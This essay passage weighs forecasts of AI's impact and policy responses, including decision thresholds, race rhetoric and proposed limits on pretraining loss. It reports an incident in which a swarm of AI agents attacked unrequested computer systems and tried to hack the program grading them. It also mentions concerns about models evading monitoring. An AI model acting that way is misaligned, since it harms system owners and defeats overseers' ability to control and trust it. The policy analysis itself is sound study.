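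The 10 percent forecast for 2027 is more informative than the 60 percent forecast, which would look just as good if the proof had come in 2039. The proof came 14 months after the survey closed. A single surprise is still modest evidence. Events that a well-calibrated panel gives a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time. Suppose they happen 30 percent of the time when a panel underestimates AI. The proof then has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of underestimation.

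The question is still officially open. Resolving it requires credible reports of a solution from the Clay Institute, and a majority of five specialists must agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports the institute's view that a computer check alone does not meet the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. Naru News's *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the rules also require publication and then a wait of at least two years. Several panelists had given low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 for this reason, so the forecasts that now seem mistaken were partly about procedure rather than mathematics.

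In spring 2026, the panel also forecast the METR time horizon. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. That implies a doubling about every seven months, much slower than the four months METR had already found for recent models. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Naam's estimate for September is 26.7 hours, nearly eight times the panel's year-end forecast, so the forecast would be too low even if Naam's estimate had a large error. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours only in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

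The panel has done better at forecasting the use of AI. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030. The share was 6.3 percent in mid-2026, and if it keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach 19 percent by the end of 2030. Silver's scale measures effects on society, which depend at least as much on how much AI is used as on what it can do, so the panel's mistakes about mathematics and time horizons are a fairly weak reason to raise its 35 percent estimate.

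### What the wording does to the answers

The panel's question lists six levels, from 5 to 10. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among listed options tend to favour equal shares, whatever the options are. Equal shares here would put 33 percent on levels 9 and 10 together, almost the same as the experts' 32 and 35 percent. The list could therefore have raised their figures for the top levels, although they did not split evenly across all six. In 2025 they gave levels 5 and 6 only 16 percent together. The institute could test for this effect by showing half the panel a version that merges levels 9 and 10.

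Naming past technologies makes the levels easier to picture, but people disagree about what level those comparisons imply. In their written reasons, some panelists argued that AI had already reached level 7, or even level 8, by 2025. Others put it at 5 or 6 and called it an extension of the internet, which Silver places at 8. The panelists disagree about AI's present level as well as its future one, so some of the spread in their 2040 forecasts comes from reading the scale differently. Asking them to rate the internet, the smartphone and current AI before forecasting would help measure how much.

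Silver's labels also suggest a prior that few respondents seem to have used. If a technology of the millennium arrives about once in a thousand years, the chance of one arriving in the 18 years to 2040 is about 1.8 percent. Moving from that prior to the experts' 35 percent takes a Bayes factor of about 30, while starting from Davidson's 8 percent for general AI takes a factor of about 6. The experts' 35 percent already includes whatever evidence they had seen, so a reader who starts from it and updates on the same evidence would count that evidence twice.

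### Whether short-range skill carries over

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on the panel gave similar answers to most questions. Superforecasters started below the experts on Silver's scale and have since halved the gap. The public remains well below both. Superforecasters are the only group chosen for a measured record of accuracy, but they earned it on questions about world politics that were settled fairly quickly, so they may not be the best judges of AI.

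Their record on AI is weaker. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But both underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and superforecasters did so by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their skill at forecasting politics did not fully carry over to AI, even on questions three years ahead. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In a separate survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews, they expected more progress on a coding benchmark than occurred in 2025.

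Murphy and colleagues plan to compare panelists' short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs, which would let them give the most accurate people more weight. That is sensible for questions such as AI's share of work hours in 2030, but it could mislead on Silver's scale. Someone who is generally enthusiastic about AI will have done well on both the Riemann proof and the time horizon, so two successes may reflect a single belief about what AI can do and count as little more than one test. Ranking AI beside electricity also depends on judgments about how fast firms reorganise, what governments permit and which effects matter most, and no result due in the next year or two tests those.

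## Acting before the answer is known

Governments and AI companies have to decide how fast to build AI, and under what rules, long before anyone can tell whether the forecasts were right. They can mistakenly treat an ordinary period as decisive (*needless action*) or a decisive period as ordinary (*needless inaction*). The harm from either mistake is easiest to see in older cases, where we know the outcome.

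### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 by about 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States already had dozens.

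The alarm of 1958 was excusable, because the agencies had little evidence about Soviet launch sites. But the build-up continued after they had that evidence. The United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, when the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that with better information the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. The swine flu vaccinations of 1976 were also needless, but officials stopped them within three months. A false alarm does much more harm when nobody has decided in advance what would end the response.

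### How talk of a race has shaped AI policy

Many American politicians and company heads now describe a race with China towards AGI, in which the winner gains a permanent lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing this race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

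Companies have since used the race to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that if America restricted work on facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website claiming that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a campaign fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China get ahead.

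It is hard to tell how much these arguments changed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. Talk of a race seems to have made AI policy more urgent without settling what the policy should be. Anthropic wanted the United States to withhold advanced chips from China, while the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to stay ahead, and the Trump administration has promoted exports of American technology for the same stated reason.

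The evidence that China is racing towards AGI is thin. Transformer finds no mention of AGI in China's main plan for AI, which is about spreading AI through industry. The country's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to explore. A public plan can leave out a secret programme, but a serious programme would need enormous computing power in one place, and the government has made no concerted effort to gather it. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but they spend far less on it than American companies do.

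*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that people are mistaking a contest between companies for one between countries. A few firms are competing for market share, but a country can gain from AI that others built, as it can from electricity. The essay argues that the race language does most harm to countries other than the United States and China, because it suggests they must pick a side when they need to find out which chips, data and models they depend on and where else they could get them.

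Urgency can also distract from present harms. In January 2020, less than two years after Zuckerberg's warning, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft because facial-recognition software had misidentified him as the thief. A debate about beating China leaves out harms like this, though the arrest doesn't show that Zuckerberg's argument caused lax rules.

Deadlines can also lower standards. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

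### Preparing too late

The pandemic Shumer used for comparison is a well-documented case of needless inaction. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the British government did not order a lockdown until 23 March. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry, which reported in November 2025, called February "a lost month". It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, or 48 percent of first-wave deaths. Such modelling is uncertain, but a large effect is plausible because infections multiply about fivefold in a week if they double every three days.

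The inquiry also found that Britain might have avoided a lockdown if it had introduced milder measures sooner, such as isolating people with symptoms. Because the government waited for certainty, it faced a more drastic choice later.

South Korea acted on much weaker evidence. On 27 January, when the country had four confirmed cases, health officials asked medical companies to develop a test. They approved the first one a week later. If the virus had died out, the country would have wasted some laboratory work. By the end of June South Korea had recorded fewer than 300 deaths, while Britain had recorded more than 40,000. Tests were only part of the reason, since South Korea had also learned from an outbreak of a related virus in 2015.

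### The case for urgency

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons for urgency in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thinks AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. He is also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over computers across the whole internet.

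This is a good answer to the critics of race talk on one point, because they object to urgency as a reason to go faster and Amodei uses it as a reason to slow down. He thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, much as experiments on bacteria would teach little about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be useful. MacAskill argued for waiting because later people would know more, and Amodei is in effect claiming that people now have enough of that knowledge.

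Preparation can also be useful in an ordinary period. When Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Those repairs are useful even if AI turns out to be no more important than the smartphone.

But Amodei has not given up on the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. If that threat is as exaggerated as the missile gap was, he is accepting the downsides of moving faster than necessary.

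### When to act

A simple rule weighs the two mistakes against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the period is decisive, *A* the cost of acting if it is ordinary, and *B* the cost of failing to act if it is decisive. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pB*. Acting is better when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which means *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*)

Suppose that putting outside inspectors into AI companies does 1 unit of harm if the danger is imaginary, and that leaving them out does 20 if it is real. Inspectors are then justified if the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If halting the training of new models for a year would do 10 units of harm in the first case and prevent the same 20 in the second, the threshold is 10/30, or about 33 percent. Davidson's prior of 8 percent for general AI by 2036 would justify the inspectors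 but not the halt. The prior of 0.23 percent from counting centuries would justify neither.

*B* includes only the loss that the measure would prevent. If a disaster would cause a loss of 400 and the inspectors would prevent a twentieth of it, *B* is 20. Counting the full 400 would make it easy to justify almost any measure.

The rule also ignores the option of waiting to learn more, which usually favours cheap measures. Suppose *p* is 20 percent. Halting now has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and never halting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4. A government could instead spend 0.2 on monitoring, learn the truth in a year, and halt then if necessary. If the delay allows 5 of the 20 units of damage, this plan has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.2. With monitoring available, an immediate halt is best only if *p* is above about 65 percent.

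That result depends on how fast the danger grows. If waiting a year lets through 18 of the 20 units, the threshold for an immediate halt falls back to 35 percent, almost what it was without monitoring. The dispute over whether AI is speeding up AI research therefore matters for policy as well as prediction. Watching for a year makes sense only for people who expect steady progress rather than a runaway acceleration.

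### Where the rule fails

People disagree about the harm a delay would do at least as much as about the probability. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because AI was slowed down in a decisive period, and those deaths must be subtracted from whatever damage the delay prevents. Someone who expects the cures and doubts the dangers could reasonably conclude that *B* is negative, in which case no probability would justify a delay.

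A huge *B* causes the opposite problem. If failing to act would cause a loss of a million units and acting would cause a loss of 10, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Someone who fears extinction could use that figure to demand a halt to all AI development, while someone who fears permanent Chinese rule could use it to demand development at full speed. The rule gives no way to choose between them, because both assume a loss so large that the probability hardly matters.

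The rule also treats *p* as fixed, but acting can change it. McNamara argued in 1967 that each side's missile programme provoked the other's. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 land-based long-range missiles, more than the United States, although historians disagree about how much it was responding to the American build-up.

In an invented example, an AI race has a 15 percent chance of happening and would do a country 20 units of damage. A crash programme costs 1 unit and halves the damage if the race happens. The expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3 without the programme and 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5 with it, so the programme looks worthwhile. But if the programme alarms a rival and raises the chance of a race to 50 percent, the expected loss becomes 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, twice that of doing nothing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the Transformer article, warns that the story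 of an AI race could become self-fulfilling in this way.

The damage isn't always permanent. In September 2026 the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed.

### Limits tied to measurements

One way to avoid overreacting or reacting too late is to agree in advance which measurements will trigger which actions. Some AI companies already do this for particular dangers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers name dangerous abilities beforehand, test for them, and tie decisions about development or release to the results. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much it helps.

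In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would place legal duties on companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These quantities are easy to check, but a company that finds more efficient methods can build a stronger model with the same computing power. Anthropic accepts this and suggests that a threshold based on models' abilities may make sense later.

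OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss is the prediction error that fell so quickly in 2026. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write out. He does not say where the first limit should be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects new "transformative capabilities" to appear as loss enters the range from 0.70 to 0.68.

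That range is narrow, equivalent to a rise from 49.7 to 50.7 percent in the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token. Loss would fall that far in about eleven months at 0.022 a year, the rate METR fitted for the period before February 2026, and in about seven weeks at the later rate of 0.156 a year. Companies would therefore have to agree on a limit, and on the conditions for passing it, well before any model came near it.

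Davidmanheim objects that the companies' figures aren't comparable. Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models would look closer to any limit set per token. A shared test set could fix this by measuring loss per character instead of per token, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build one.

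A harder problem is that loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, gives his comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also fears that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wants companies to also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

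A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be infinite, and it would comply with any limit while remaining just as useful. An auditor would notice that trick, but would need to inspect the training methods and data to find subtler ones.

Their main worry is that research would continue while a limit was in force. Unused discoveries would pile up, and a company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the discoveries, could then advance very quickly. This may already have happened by accident at OpenAI, if its rapid progress in 2026 came from a two-year backlog of research. They still favour a limit because gaining time now is useful unless the later surge does more harm than the delay did good. They would also restrict research into better pretraining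 methods. This would reduce the backlog, but compliance would be harder to check.

### Anthropic's waiting period

Amodei proposes that when a company finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it should have to wait before using that model in AI research to improve future ones. This waiting period is one of five elements he wants in a federal law. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and a broader duty to pace development.

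Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which he considers "very substantial" when American rivals are only a few months apart.

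If a company finishes a better model every four months and normally uses it for research immediately, waiting 14 days first would lengthen each cycle by about 12 percent, and waiting 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 percent. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Fourteen days may be enough to run more safety tests but would do little to slow a real acceleration.

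In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should set its own pace at all, and why people should trust the company that is currently winning. His objection is a reason to prefer law to promises, and Amodei is asking for a law. The objection has more force against the details of that law, since a leading company has an interest in rules that its rivals would find harder to follow.

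Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the strategy behind the proposal in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good safety practices spread to its competitors. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's lead also pushes competitors to build stronger AI sooner, and that this is a bad trade if the best current practices are far from adequate.

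A law would face political obstacles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, but that Democrats, who favour it more, take control of Congress in January. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto what they pass. Companies can't easily replace a law with an agreement among themselves, because some kinds of coordination between them raise legal difficulties without government support, as Amodei acknowledges.

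### Signs to watch

For 2027, Lorica suggests watching how much of the work on new models AI does and whether people get better at monitoring it. Better monitoring would reduce the danger and so weaken the case for drastic limits, but it wouldn't change how much of a turning point AI is. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early results on a test called InnovationEval that AI can't yet automate AI research.

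The table lists observations that should change a reader's probability for one of the claims. The cut-offs are judgment calls, and readers who prefer different ones should write them down before the results arrive.

| What to watch | Raises the probability | Lowers the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pace: yearly fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | It stays near 0.156 through 2027. | It drops towards 0.047, its average since late 2022. |
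| Pace: AI doing AI research | Systems improve their own training without people directing them. | People still choose and direct most of the research in 2030. |
| Pace: share of American work hours in which people use AI (6.3% in mid-2026) | It is well above 19% by the end of 2030. | It is still below 10% by then. |
| Size: new firms designed around AI | They take much of the business in several large industries within two or three years. | Older firms adopt AI gradually and keep their customers. |
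| Size: growth in American output per hour | It reaches about 7% in a year without a recovery from recession to explain it. | It still averages 1.5% in the late 2030s, after firms have had time to reorganise. |
| Lasting influence: rules and ownership of AI | Later governments try to change arrangements made in the late 2020s and find that they can't. | They replace those arrangements at ordinary cost. |
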